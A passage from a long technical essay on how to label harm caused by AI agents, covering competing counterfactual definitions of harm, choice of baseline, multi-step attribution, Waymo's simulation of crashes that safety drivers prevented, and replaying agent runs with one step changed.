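Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by measuring only the direct harm, which leaves out the action's effect on what other people do. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom, because no rule determines which effects to leave out. Richens and colleagues reply with two cases. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob and thereby stops a better thief from taking $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive who would otherwise have been tortured to death. The two cases have the same causal structure, yet the thief seems to have harmed Bob, while the shooter, all things considered, seems not to have harmed the captive. Richens and colleagues conclude that harm can be direct or total, and that one has to say which is meant. Beckers and colleagues could separate the cases by giving the captive a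 lower default, but the modeller would then have to judge which default to use.

Suppose an agent deletes a folder an hour before a scheduled clean-up would have deleted it. The direct harm is the loss of the folder, and the total harm is the loss of an hour's access to it. If a rater labels the deletion only as "harmful", a reader can't tell which of these the rater meant.

Omissions raise a different problem, because failing to help someone isn't always harming them. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, but it would be odd to say that Batman harmed him. Both definitions avoid that conclusion by comparing the outcome with a default, and Robin had no reason to expect any clubs. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received a set every season, the default changes and there is harm. Similarly, the clinic's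 agent does no harm by failing to spot an unrelated illness in a patient's file, assuming that nobody expects it to look for one. Failing to check the laboratory's system can count as harm, because that check is part of handling a test booking properly. A rater can also use the default to label an omission that has no step number.

Holding facts fixed gave the right answer for the refugees, but it seems to give the wrong one in a counterexample from Richens and colleagues. A soldier is drowning while an officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will fire if he doesn't. The officer stays where he is and the soldier dies, as he would have anyway. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have worked, so on Beckers and colleagues' definition the officer harmed the soldier.

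In the case closest to AI agents, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead. The driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, but the cars will collide in 8. The car steers into the safety fence and Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been in the collision. Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. With doing nothing as the default action, Richens and colleagues' formula gives a harm of $\max\{0, 0 - 0.5\} = 0$.

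Beckers and colleagues distinguish between harm and strict harm. With no injury as the default level, hitting the fence harmed Bob, because if we hold fixed that he never hit the other car, he would have been unhurt without the fence. But it was not a strict harm, because doing nothing would have been worse for him. The manufacturer can therefore admit the harm and say that it was justified. Bob claims that he could have swerved round the stationary car if the system had alerted him. If he is right, and alerting him counts as one of the car's options, the harm was strict. Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which alternatives the car had, and they can't settle that with any definition of harm.

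### Should we give up the concept?

Problems like these led the philosopher Ben Bradley to argue in 2012 that we should stop using the concept of harm. He thought the two most serious were pre-emption and the difference between harming people and failing to benefit them. In a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, he calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and recommends replacing it with better-behaved concepts.

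Beckers and colleagues reply that lawmakers will use the word regardless. The European Commission's proposal for its AI Act mentioned harm more than 25 times, and the Commission acknowledged that defining it was important. Software also needs a definition because it can't fall back on an informal understanding of harm, as people can. Beckers and colleagues intend their definition to make people state their assumptions, so that Bob and the manufacturer can see what they are arguing about. They don't expect it to produce a single correct verdict in every case.

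The reply is reasonable, but Bradley's advice has some merit for labelling. A rater could drop the word "harm" and record how much worse off the patient was than under a named baseline, and whether that comparison includes effects on other people's behaviour. This would avoid arguments over whether a pre-empted loss is "really" a harm, though the rater would still have to choose a baseline, because "worse off" implies a comparison.

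### Which baseline suits an agent?

Four baselines are plausible for an agent: doing nothing, what a competent human would have done, what the user asked for, and the best action available. The answer for the clinic run depends on which one is used. The table below assumes that both orders went out, with the same invented risks of a bleed. It also assumes that a patient who stops taking warfarin has a 5% risk of a stroke, that a stroke is as bad as a bleed, and that another drug would have cut the risk of a bleed to 0.5%. For simplicity, it ignores strokes among patients who take either drug.

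| Baseline | What would have happened | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | No renewal, so the patient stops taking warfarin | 0 to 4% |
| A competent pharmacist | Renewal, and the test goes ahead | 3% to 4% |
| The clinic's instruction | If it was only to renew prescriptions, the test goes ahead | 3% to 4% |
| | If it was to cancel this test, the same as in the run | 0 |
| The best available action | A switch to the safer drug | 3.5% to 4% |

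Doing nothing is the simplest baseline, and it suits questions about whether a drug or a tool is dangerous in itself, but it works badly for an agent with a job to do. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues point out that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. By the same logic, an agent that refused every renewal would count as harmless. Richens and colleagues reply that they claimed only that the default is no worse than itself, not that it is harmless, and that when a doctor neglects a duty to treat, the proper default is treatment. That reply is fair, but it means that doing nothing can't be the general baseline.

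The user's instruction is a convenient baseline because it is usually in the record. OSGuard's annotators use something similar when they look for side effects beyond what the task requires. But the person who gives the instruction is often not the person who gets hurt. If the clinic had told the agent to cancel the test, comparing the agent's action with the instruction would show no harm, although the patient would be just as likely to bleed. A departure from the instruction is therefore better recorded as a permission violation than as harm.

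Comparing with the best available action is the strictest option. Beckers and colleagues' measure partly does this. It considers every alternative and takes the largest loss that the action caused, but ignores any part of an alternative that is better than the default level. With a cure as the default, they get harm of 16% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 2, instead of 0 and 10%. Every death on treatment 2 counts because the drug itself killed the patient. Of the 20% who die on treatment 1, four in five would have survived on treatment 2, which gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

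Richens and colleagues object that medicine usually measures harm by comparison with patients who get a placebo or no treatment, not with a group in which every patient gets whatever works best for them. They accept that a comparison with the best action may suit a doctor who can foresee how each patient will respond. For agents, the comparison should probably be with the best action given what the agent could have found out. The clinic's agent could have found out about the first test because it had access to the laboratory's system.

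A competent human seems the best default for most labels, because this is close to the standard of due care that already applies to people in the same job. Competent humans make mistakes too, but Richens and colleagues allow the default to be a mixture of actions, which can include those mistakes. If one competent pharmacist in ten would also have cancelled the test, the harm falls by a tenth, to between 2.7% and 3.6%.

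Choosing the comparison is harder when the software is better than people overall. Beckers and colleagues describe a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what would have happened under a human doctor, who would probably have caught the tumour. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy, so the fair comparison is with what could have happened under that policy. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a label for a single run has to use the family's, because the hospital's argument is about the whole set of runs.

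Whatever the baseline, it should stay the same across the runs or versions being compared. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) uses invented results for tuberculosis to show what can happen when the baseline changes. It ranks six outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure with no side effects).

| | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 of patients get rank 1, 5/6 get rank 4 | 3.5 |
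| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get rank 2, 1/2 get rank 5 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get rank 3, 1/6 get rank 6 | 3.5 |

Suppose at least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two thirds would do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that changes its standard treatment whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose will move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which leaves most patients worse off than when it started. Comparing average outcomes never produces such a cycle, which is Sawant and Stensrud's argument for using averages. The hospital's rule produces one because it counts how many patients lose but not how much they lose, and because its baseline changes with each switch. A company that compares each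 new version of its agent only with the previous one could make the same mistake.

### When no single step is enough

The formula for harm applies to a single action, but the clinic run has 80 steps. Renewing the warfarin is safe enough if the test goes ahead, and cancelling the test is safe if the patient has stopped taking warfarin, so undoing either step would have removed most of the risk of a bleed. Leaving strokes aside, a rater who scores the steps one at a time will find harm of 4% for the renewal and 3% to 4% for the cancellation. Adding these gives 7% to 8%, although the patient's total risk of a bleed is only 4%.

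Scoring steps one at a time can also miss harm completely. Suppose an agent makes twelve purchases of $100 from an account that holds $1,000, and the bank charges the owner for going overdrawn. If the agent had skipped any one purchase, it would still have spent $1,100 and the bank would still have charged the owner, so no single purchase made a difference. Beckers and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by letting several events together be a cause, as long as none of them is superfluous. Skipping any two purchases would have kept the account within its limit, so every pair of purchases is a cause of the charge, and every purchase belongs to such a pair.

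For treatments that involve a series of decisions, Richens and colleagues suggest comparing the immediate reward from each step with the reward that a default policy, such as the standard rules for treating a disease, would have brought. This works if the damage appears immediately after the step that caused it. Cancelling a blood test has no effect on the patient's health that day, so it would score 0 unless the reward included the later risk. It is simpler to treat the whole run as one action and compare it with how a competent pharmacist would have handled the same queue. This counts the risk once, though it doesn't show which step to fix.

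Anyone who imagines one step changed also has to decide what happens to the later ones. In an example that Beckers and colleagues discuss, Barney takes pill A on Monday and therefore skips pill B on Tuesday, wrongly believing that A works best alone. A alone partly cures him, both pills would have cured him completely, and nothing would have helped without A. He would have been worse off if he hadn't taken A, so the harm came from skipping B.

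The same issue comes up in the clinic, where the agent might never have opened the patient's test bookings if it had not renewed the warfarin. A rater can keep the rest of the run as it was, or consider what the agent would have done after the changed step, which somebody could estimate by rerunning the agent from there. The two comparisons may give different answers, so the label should state which one the rater used.

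### What conduct reveals about the harm an agent expects

A rater who wants to know whether an agent meant any harm needs to know what harm it expected. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can learn about this from behaviour alone. They assume that the agent acts on an internal causal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the setting where the observer watches the agent. The observer sees the decisions and their results but not the model. For their result about harm, they classify each outcome as either good or bad.

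They prove that the observed success rates put limits on the harm that the agent expects from a decision, and that no tighter limits are possible without more information. This is because, as with the patients in the trial, the agent's model may link what happens after one decision to what would have happened after another in any way that fits the totals.

However, their printed formula doesn't match their definition of harm. If 80% of patients survive with a treatment and 50% survive without it, the formula gives harm of between 30% and 50%, although only 20% of treated patients die. It actually bounds the share of patients who would live with or without the treatment. Their definition gives harm of between 0 and 20%, as before.

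An observer can learn even less from an agent's behaviour about whether it considers its decisions fair, meaning that a person of another race or gender would have got the same result. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with an agent that sees no unfairness in what it does. They also show that if the agent learns that its environment has changed, but not how, an observer can't rule out any of its possible decisions.

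The clinic's agent doesn't satisfy the theorem's main assumption. It took the second entry for a duplicate, so it presumably expected no harm from cancelling it, but the real risk was between 3% and 4%. An observer who applied the theorem would wrongly conclude that the agent knew about this risk.

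## How did Waymo judge crashes that its safety drivers prevented?

To label the halted clinic run, we have to estimate what would have happened if the pharmacist had not stepped in. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has had to make thousands of such estimates. In 2019 nearly all of its test cars in Phoenix, Arizona, had a trained operator behind the wheel who could take over. When an operator did, nobody saw what the car would have done next. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, explain how the company estimated those outcomes over 6.1 million miles. The counterfactual here removes the human's intervention and keeps the machine's conduct the same, whereas a baseline for harm replaces the machine's conduct with something else.

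### Restarting the car

For each takeover, Waymo works through up to four steps:

1. It loads the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover into a simulator, along with what the sensors recorded, and lets the driving software carry on from there.
2. It checks whether the simulated car ever occupies the same space as another road user, who at this stage moves exactly as in the recording.
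3. If the two overlap, it replaces the other road user's recorded motion with a model of how people avoid collisions. The modelled person notices the danger after a delay, then brakes or swerves as hard as a person plausibly could.
4. If they still touch, it grades the contact by what the car hit, how fast and at what angle, using methods that it developed from national crash databases.

Schwall and colleagues illustrate the third step with a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the driver behind never has to brake. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind drives through it. A real driver would probably have braked, so counting this as a crash would be a mistake.

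The simulator runs the software version the car was using at the time. Waymo had improved newer versions by studying these same takeovers, so if a newer version had crashed less in the simulator, the result would have been misleading.

The grades come from ISO 26262, an international safety standard for road vehicles. S0 means no injury is expected, and S1 means at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse. S2 and S3 cover severe to critical injuries. Schwall and colleagues also split S1 by whether an airbag went off, or would have, in any vehicle involved.

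### What the simulations found

The simulation showed no contact after more than 99.9% of takeovers, but only a tiny fraction of takeovers had anything to do with safety.

The cars had 20 real contacts. In another 27 cases, an operator took over and avoided contact, but contact occurred in a simulation where the software kept driving. Two of the real contacts also happened after an operator had taken over, and both were somewhat worse in simulation. Schwall and colleagues grade those two by the simulated version, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated outcomes.

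| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated | Airbag level (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the car | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 | 8 |

Counting only the actual contacts would have given Waymo's engineers a distorted picture of the car's weaknesses and led them to work on the wrong problem. In all 14 of the actual rear-end collisions, someone else drove into the back of the Waymo car, which an operator can do little to prevent. Operators can prevent crashes at junctions and evidently did, so almost none of the actual contacts were of that kind. The prevented crashes also tended to be worse, with 13 of the 29 simulated outcomes rated S1, compared with 4 of the 18 actual ones.

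None of the 47 contacts reached S2 or S3. The worst, a simulated collision with a car that turned left across the Waymo car's path, was close to the S2 boundary. Schwall and colleagues say that 6.1 million miles is too few to draw conclusions about severe crashes, and a rough calculation supports them. Waymo now estimates that human drivers in Phoenix have 0.10 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average about 0.6 such crashes over 6.1 million miles, with a 54% chance of having none.

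### One reaction per driver

Real drivers differ in how they respond, and the same driver may be watching the road one minute and reading a message the next. For the published results, Waymo used a driver model that always gives the same response to the same situation. Schwall and colleagues chose this approach for "transparency and simplicity". Waymo also uses models with a range of responses, according to a companion paper on its safety methods (Waymo, 2020).

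This choice affects the count. If $p_i$ is the chance of contact after takeover $i$, allowing for all the ways the other person might have reacted, then

expected contacts = $p_1 + p_2 + \ldots + p_N$

where $N$ is the number of takeovers. The single-response model in effect rounds each $p_i$ to 0 or 1. Suppose there are 1,000 takeovers in which a typical driver would have braked in time but 3% of drivers would not. The model counts no contacts, although the expected number is 30. It also errs in the other direction, by counting a full crash where some drivers would have escaped, but there are probably far more near misses than crashes to round.

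According to the published figures, 27 contacts were less than 0.1% of takeovers, so there were more than 27,000 takeovers. If those marked as safe had an average chance of contact of just 1 in 1,000, they would add about 27 contacts, doubling the number found only by simulation. The true average may be much lower, since many takeovers probably happened with nobody nearby, but we can't determine it from the results.

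The order of the steps also adds a bias. Waymo models another person's reaction only if the first check finds an overlap, so the model can remove a simulated crash but cannot add one. Suppose the car is slowing near a side road when the operator takes over and speeds up, so a driver waiting in the side road stays put. Without the takeover, that driver might have pulled out in front of the car. But the recording shows the other car standing still, so the simulator finds no overlap and Waymo counts no prevented crash.

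Sometimes Waymo did not use the model. In one case, a car came towards a Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo vehicle stops and the other car hits it at 29 mph, because Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. This assumption is reasonable and makes the result look worse for Waymo, but it is still a rater's judgment about an unknown driver's state of mind.

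The simulation covers only the few seconds after a takeover, so errors have little time to build up. It stops at the first impact, so if a car is pushed into another lane and hit again, only the first hit is graded. Schwall and colleagues justify stopping there with data on police-reported crashes between vehicles on similar roads. In 99% of those crashes, and 95% of the fatal ones, there was either no second collision or one that was no worse than the first.

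Schwall and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They call the simulations "informative, but not definitive", and accept that some simulated crashes might never have happened and that some takeovers marked as safe might have prevented a crash. They suggest that assigning probabilities to outcomes could improve the method.

### Waymo as its own examiner

Waymo built the car, the simulator and the models of human reactions, and decided how to grade the results. It published every contact, with diagrams of the worst, so sceptics can dispute individual cases. Waymo also says it uses closed-course tests to check parts of the simulator, such as whether the simulated car brakes as hard as the real one. But the models of human reactions are proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun any of the 27,000 or more takeovers.

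Waymo's later paper, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), describes a reference model of a human driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). Waymo uses NIEON as a standard for its own car to meet. It would be a poor guide to how the driver behind would react, since that driver may well be impaired or looking elsewhere.

Self-grading also affects which facts get emphasis. Schwall and colleagues list what another driver did wrong in each of the eight airbag-level events, such as running a red light or failing to yield. The lists seem accurate, but five of those events were simulated, and in at least three of the five the operator avoided any contact. An alert human therefore coped with the other driver's mistake in cases where Waymo's own simulator predicted that the software would not. Schwall and colleagues fairly warn against comparing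 operators with ordinary drivers, because operators have good records, get special training and only have to watch for trouble, but that doesn't make those crashes unavoidable.

Waymo could have checked its simulation more directly by taking events in which nobody intervened, cutting the recording a few seconds before the end, running the same simulation and comparing the result with what really happened. Schwall and colleagues report no such test.

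### What driverless cars did later

Since 2020, Waymo's cars have driven many miles with nobody at the wheel, which provides a rough test of the simulations. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) reports 20 contacts in the first million driverless miles, compared with about 7.7 per million miles in the earlier data, including simulated contacts. None of the 20 led to a reported injury, and only two were comparable to crashes in a federal database of police-reported collisions in which at least one vehicle was towed. The higher rate may mean that the simulations missed minor bumps, but Waymo was also operating in California by then, and its software had changed.

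The newest peer-reviewed results come from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million driverless miles. The largest reduction relative to human drivers was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes with injuries were also significantly rarer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of rates per mile, and its results are consistent with these.

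Waymo has since extended the comparison on its public data page. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Airbag deployments suit a comparison with the 2020 data because both sources count airbags in any vehicle involved, though the crash categories match only roughly.

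| Airbag-level crashes per million miles | 2019–20, actual and simulated | Driverless, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 1.3 | 0.29 |
| Angled or intersection | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Rear-end | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| Single vehicle | 0 | 0 |

In 2020, Schwall and colleagues found no case, actual or simulated, of the car leaving the road or hitting a fixed object. That pattern has held up well in the driverless data, which include no single-vehicle crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with the 54 that human drivers would have had.

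The overall 2020 figure of 1.3 crashes per million miles is almost the same as the 1.32 that Waymo now uses for human drivers in Phoenix, so without its operators the 2019 car might have been no safer than a person by this measure. Driverless cars have since had less than a quarter as many such crashes per mile. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop, since the eight crashes behind the 2020 figure are compatible with a true rate of roughly 0.6 to 2.6. The move to other cities doesn't explain it either, because the driverless rate in Phoenix alone is 0.30.

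Either the software got much better or the simulator was too pessimistic. Both explanations fit the steepest fall, which was at intersections, where four of the five airbag-level crashes in the earlier data were simulated. Waymo used simulated crashes to find and fix faults in its software, so correctly predicting a crash would have helped prevent later ones. The later record is good evidence that today's cars crash less than people do, but weak evidence about whether any of the 29 simulated outcomes was right.

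A fair test would need driverless miles from the same period and software. Waymo had only 65,000 such miles, with one contact, a rear-end collision that set off the other car's airbag. The overall contact rate predicts about half a contact over that distance. One contact is consistent with that, but Waymo chose the end date to include this collision.

The later figures have some outside support. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, over about 50 million miles, though Waymo supplied the mileage. About half of the Waymo cars in those crashes were empty, which lowers the number of injuries but not the number of crashes.

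Even this comparison of real crashes depended on a counterfactual label. Waymo has to report minor bumps that human drivers rarely report, so Teoh and colleagues read the crash narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They accepted a label if two of the three authors agreed, and discussed the rest. Of 736 crashes across all companies, they judged 22% to be definitely or possibly reportable. To check their labels, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the crashes they had labeled definitely reportable, 42% of those labeled possibly reportable and 16% of the others. They describe their method as subjective and say it can't keep up with the growing number of crashes.

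### What carries over to software agents

Two features of Waymo's method carry over fairly directly to software agents. The first is a record of what happened before the intervention. An agent's trajectory is such a record, since it contains what the agent had read and done until someone stopped it. The second is a known software version, which is available for an agent if someone logged the model, its instructions and its settings. Even so, a language model may not act the same way twice.

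Waymo's way of keeping records would also work for a clinic. The company analyses every takeover, including the uneventful ones, and Schwall and colleagues count actual and simulated outcomes separately. If a clinic reviewed only its alarming halts, it could not tell what share of all halts had prevented harm.

Waymo's method relies on a short time horizon and well-studied physics, and the clinic case has neither. Within a few seconds of a takeover, two cars have either collided or missed each other, and impact speed is a decent guide to injury. The clinic's agent had already finished its work when the pharmacist halted it, so restarting it would reveal almost nothing. The harm depends on whether the laboratory would have questioned the cancellation and how the patient's blood would have changed over the following weeks.

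Some agent errors are closer to the car's situation. If an agent tries to delete a database, the result depends mostly on software with known rules, and an engineer can look up where the backups are. The clinic could also borrow Waymo's approach to human reactions, which starts from records of how people behaved in real emergencies. If the laboratory has received 500 mistaken cancellations over the years and queried 50 of them, a rater can put the chance of a rescue at about 10% instead of assuming a single response, though this estimate would give no information about the bleed.

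## Can a run be replayed with one step changed?

Waymo restarted its software from the moment of a takeover. With an agent that works in software, an engineer can go back to any earlier step and change what the agent did there. If harm then follows less often, the original step contributed to it. This suits the clinic run, where the agent made its mistake before the halt. The procedure is:

1. Restore a copy of the environment to its state just before the chosen step.
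2. Carry out a different action in a sandbox, in place of the agent's own, and show the agent the result.
3. Let the same agent carry on to the end, choosing its own actions.
4. Check whether the run ended in harm.
5. Repeat all this many times, then do the same with the agent's original action as a control.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this procedure to test whether a language model can rescue another agent's failed run by changing one action. They compare how often the agent succeeds, but the same comparison works for harm:

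effect of the step = (harmful re-runs with the original action − harmful re-runs with the replacement) / $K$

where $K$ is the number of re-runs of each kind.

*DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring sandboxes, distinguishes the files on disk from the memory of running programs. If an engineer restores only the files, a program may still be working with the contents of a file that no longer exists. Canale and Soulis instead start from the beginning of the run, repeat every recorded action and check that each reply matches the recorded one exactly.

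Suppose the clinic has a test copy of its systems. In the original run, the agent listed the warfarin patient's test bookings, saw two entries and cancelled one. An engineer goes back to just before the listing and has the agent look up the patient's results in the laboratory's system instead. A re-run counts as harmful if it ends with the warfarin renewed and no test booked. With invented results:

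| Re-runs of each kind | Harmful, original action | Harmful, lookup | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 40 points | −2 to 67 points |
| 100 | 60 | 20 | 40 points | 27 to 51 points |

With 10 re-runs, we can't rule out that the lookup made no difference. With 100, it clearly helps, but we still can't tell whether it prevents the bad ending in a quarter of runs or in half. Rare harms are harder to rule out. If none of 10 re-runs ends in harm, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, and even after 100 harmless re-runs it could be as high as 3%.

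An engineer can also use replay to test the effect of an omission by inserting the missing check. In *ReplayRCA*, making the agent read something it had skipped raised its success rate by 41 points on average, almost as much as correcting the faulty operation directly.

### Why one re-run proves little

A language model chooses its words partly at random, and tools can fail at random too, so a re-run may end differently even if nobody changes anything. Canale and Soulis measured how often this happens in 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop's back office, choosing tasks that the agent failed repeatedly. They restarted each run from a random step with the agent's original action, and 27.7% of the re-runs succeeded. A single success after changing a step in one of these runs would therefore be weak evidence that the change was responsible.

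In one example, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because of a missing or incomplete email. Seven models proposed a different email at step 43, and all five re-runs of each proposal succeeded, compared with one of five controls. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42. None of its five re-runs succeeded, but three of the five controls did. The controls probably did better from step 42 because the agent got to write the email again, but with only five controls at each step, some of the difference may be luck.

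The simplest remedy is to average over many re-runs, as in the table. But *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses replay to train coding agents, warns that averaging can't generally remove a systematic shift. If the laboratory's system always responds in the test copy but is often down in reality, a thousand re-runs will give a precise but biased estimate of what would happen in the real clinic.

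The other remedy is to hold the randomness fixed, so that both versions of the run face the same random events. If one known starting number determines all the randomness, a single re-run can be enough. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) does this with a simulated robot. It replaces one recovery manoeuvre with "continue", then labels the manoeuvre needed, unnecessary, harmful or unclear according to how the robot fares.

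For a language model, the randomness lies in how it picks each token (a word or part of a word). The model gives every possible token a score, and a common way to sample is to add random noise to each score and take the highest total. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, reuse the same noise to compare different models. Their formula also applies to two versions of a run:

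variance with separate noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × covariance

Sharing noise between the two versions lowers the variance of the difference between their results if both tend to go wrong on the same draws, because their covariance is then positive. In the clinic example, the variance with separate noise is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40 for each pair of re-runs. Suppose every draw that ends badly with the lookup also ends badly without it. The covariance is then 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the variance falls by twice that to 0.24, so 60 pairs with shared noise are as informative as 100 with separate noise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples with shared noise, though they used standard test questions, not long runs.

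Sharing the noise across an agent's run is harder. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that reusing the random seed is not enough if the changed input has a different number of tokens. After a few steps, the two runs may also have so little in common that it is unclear which random draws should match.

### Carrying over the meaning, not the token

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper objection to holding token noise fixed. Methods such as that in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infer which noise could have produced the observed text, then reuse it in the changed situation. This always makes the observed token more likely, even if the token now means something else.

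Pona and colleagues imagine an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the replay, the agent meets a lion in the jungle instead, and option 2 is to face the lion. The token-level method makes option 2 more likely in the replay, so it predicts boldness from an agent that has just been cautious. The same could happen in the clinic if the agent wrote "cancel 2" and an engineer reran the step with the bookings in a different order. The method would make the agent more likely to cancel whichever booking was now second.

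They instead choose a feature that keeps its meaning across situations, such as caution. They infer what the observed action implies about that feature, predict the feature in the new situation, and give more weight to actions that fit the prediction. The method needs only samples of the agent's behaviour, so it also works for models whose internals are secret.

In one test, researchers altered GPT-2-XL so that its short biographies of men would be about women, and checked whether the person's profession changed as a side effect. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with the token-level method and in 4% with the researchers' own method. The gap is large, but they designed their method to preserve the profession, so the test partly measures whether it works as intended. Nobody knows which biography the altered model would have written. A rater would also have to decide which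 feature matters, and an agent that is cautious about deleting files may be careless about blood tests.

In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) produce a set of possible outcomes, rather than a single one, for agents that control wireless networks. The set is calibrated to contain the true outcome with high probability. If the method were applied to harm labels, a set containing both "harm" and "no harm" would mean "undetermined".

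### Finding the step that mattered

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents software that searches a failed run for the step that caused the failure. The software can resample the agent's action, force a particular action, change a tool's reply, edit the history the agent sees or switch to another model. It assigns blame mostly by resampling, which means it keeps everything before a step unchanged, lets the agent choose again and runs the rest forward $K$ times to see how often the bad outcome returns.

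Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it. A harmless first step can seem important because the agent gets another chance at the later decision that actually went wrong. To avoid this, Shah blames the latest step at which redrawing has a clear effect, meaning that the confidence interval excludes zero. However, the answer depends on $K$, because more re-runs narrow the intervals and may move the blame to a later step with only a slight effect.

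For failures that need two mistakes, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. It averages what each step adds over every possible order of fixing the steps at their original actions. In Shah's test case, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. The known total effect is 0.91, which implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Fixing one step at its bad action raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.3 if the other is redrawn, and from 0.3 to 1 if the other is also fixed. Each step's Shapley value is the average of these increases, 0.21 and 0.70, which is 0.455. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about 0 for an irrelevant third step. Changing one step at a time, with the other left bad, would have given 0.7 for each, for a total of 1.4 instead of 0.91.

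This is a good check of the arithmetic, but Shah validates the method only on artificial cases like this one, not on real agents. Redrawing also misses mistakes that the agent makes every time. If the clinic's agent always mistakes the second entry for a duplicate, redrawing that step changes nothing, so the method assigns it no blame. Forcing a different action would reveal the mistake, but somebody has to choose the action. In *Thought Branches*, Macar (2025) found that hand-made edits to a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects compared with redrawing until the model itself produced the wanted change. It may therefore be better to redraw until the agent checks the laboratory's system without being forced to, if it ever does.

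### When nobody can run the changed action

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose three small corrections to each step of a failed run. A step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. The paper reports repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

| Tasks | Failed | Repaired | How they checked the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
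| Python programming | 488 | 201 | Ran the code |
| School mathematics | 330 | 173 | Language model's prediction |
| Difficult web questions | 146 | 32 | Language model's prediction |
| Medical web research | 335 | 149 | Language model's prediction |

For 354 of the 555 repairs (64%), a language model predicted how the corrected run would have ended. Judging harm will often depend on such predictions, and replay is then only as accurate as the judge model's predictions.

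Bonagiri and colleagues audited 30 of the predicted repairs from each of the two web-based sets. The prediction was right in 20 of the 22 clear web cases (90.9%) and 25 of the 29 clear medical ones (86.2%). These rates are encouraging, but the web figure drops to 67% if the prediction was wrong in all eight unclear cases. The audit also covered only predicted successes, so we don't know how many real repairs the model missed. An auditor can look up the correct answers to these questions, but there is no such answer to look up for a halted prescription.

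Other parts of the design make the repairs look easier than they would be for a rater. The model that wrote the corrections received the correct answer in its prompt, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of corrections that worked fell from 63% to 41% on the web questions and from 65% to 59% on the medical ones. The study also has no control. If each re-run had a 27.7% chance of succeeding by luck, as in *ReplayRCA*, three attempts would produce at least one success 62% of the time. The chance may be much lower on these tasks, but Bonagiri and colleagues don't measure it. Even in the programming results, the only ones from real execution, the 523 passes and 488 failures add up to 64 more than the 947 tasks.

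### A reporting standard for replay

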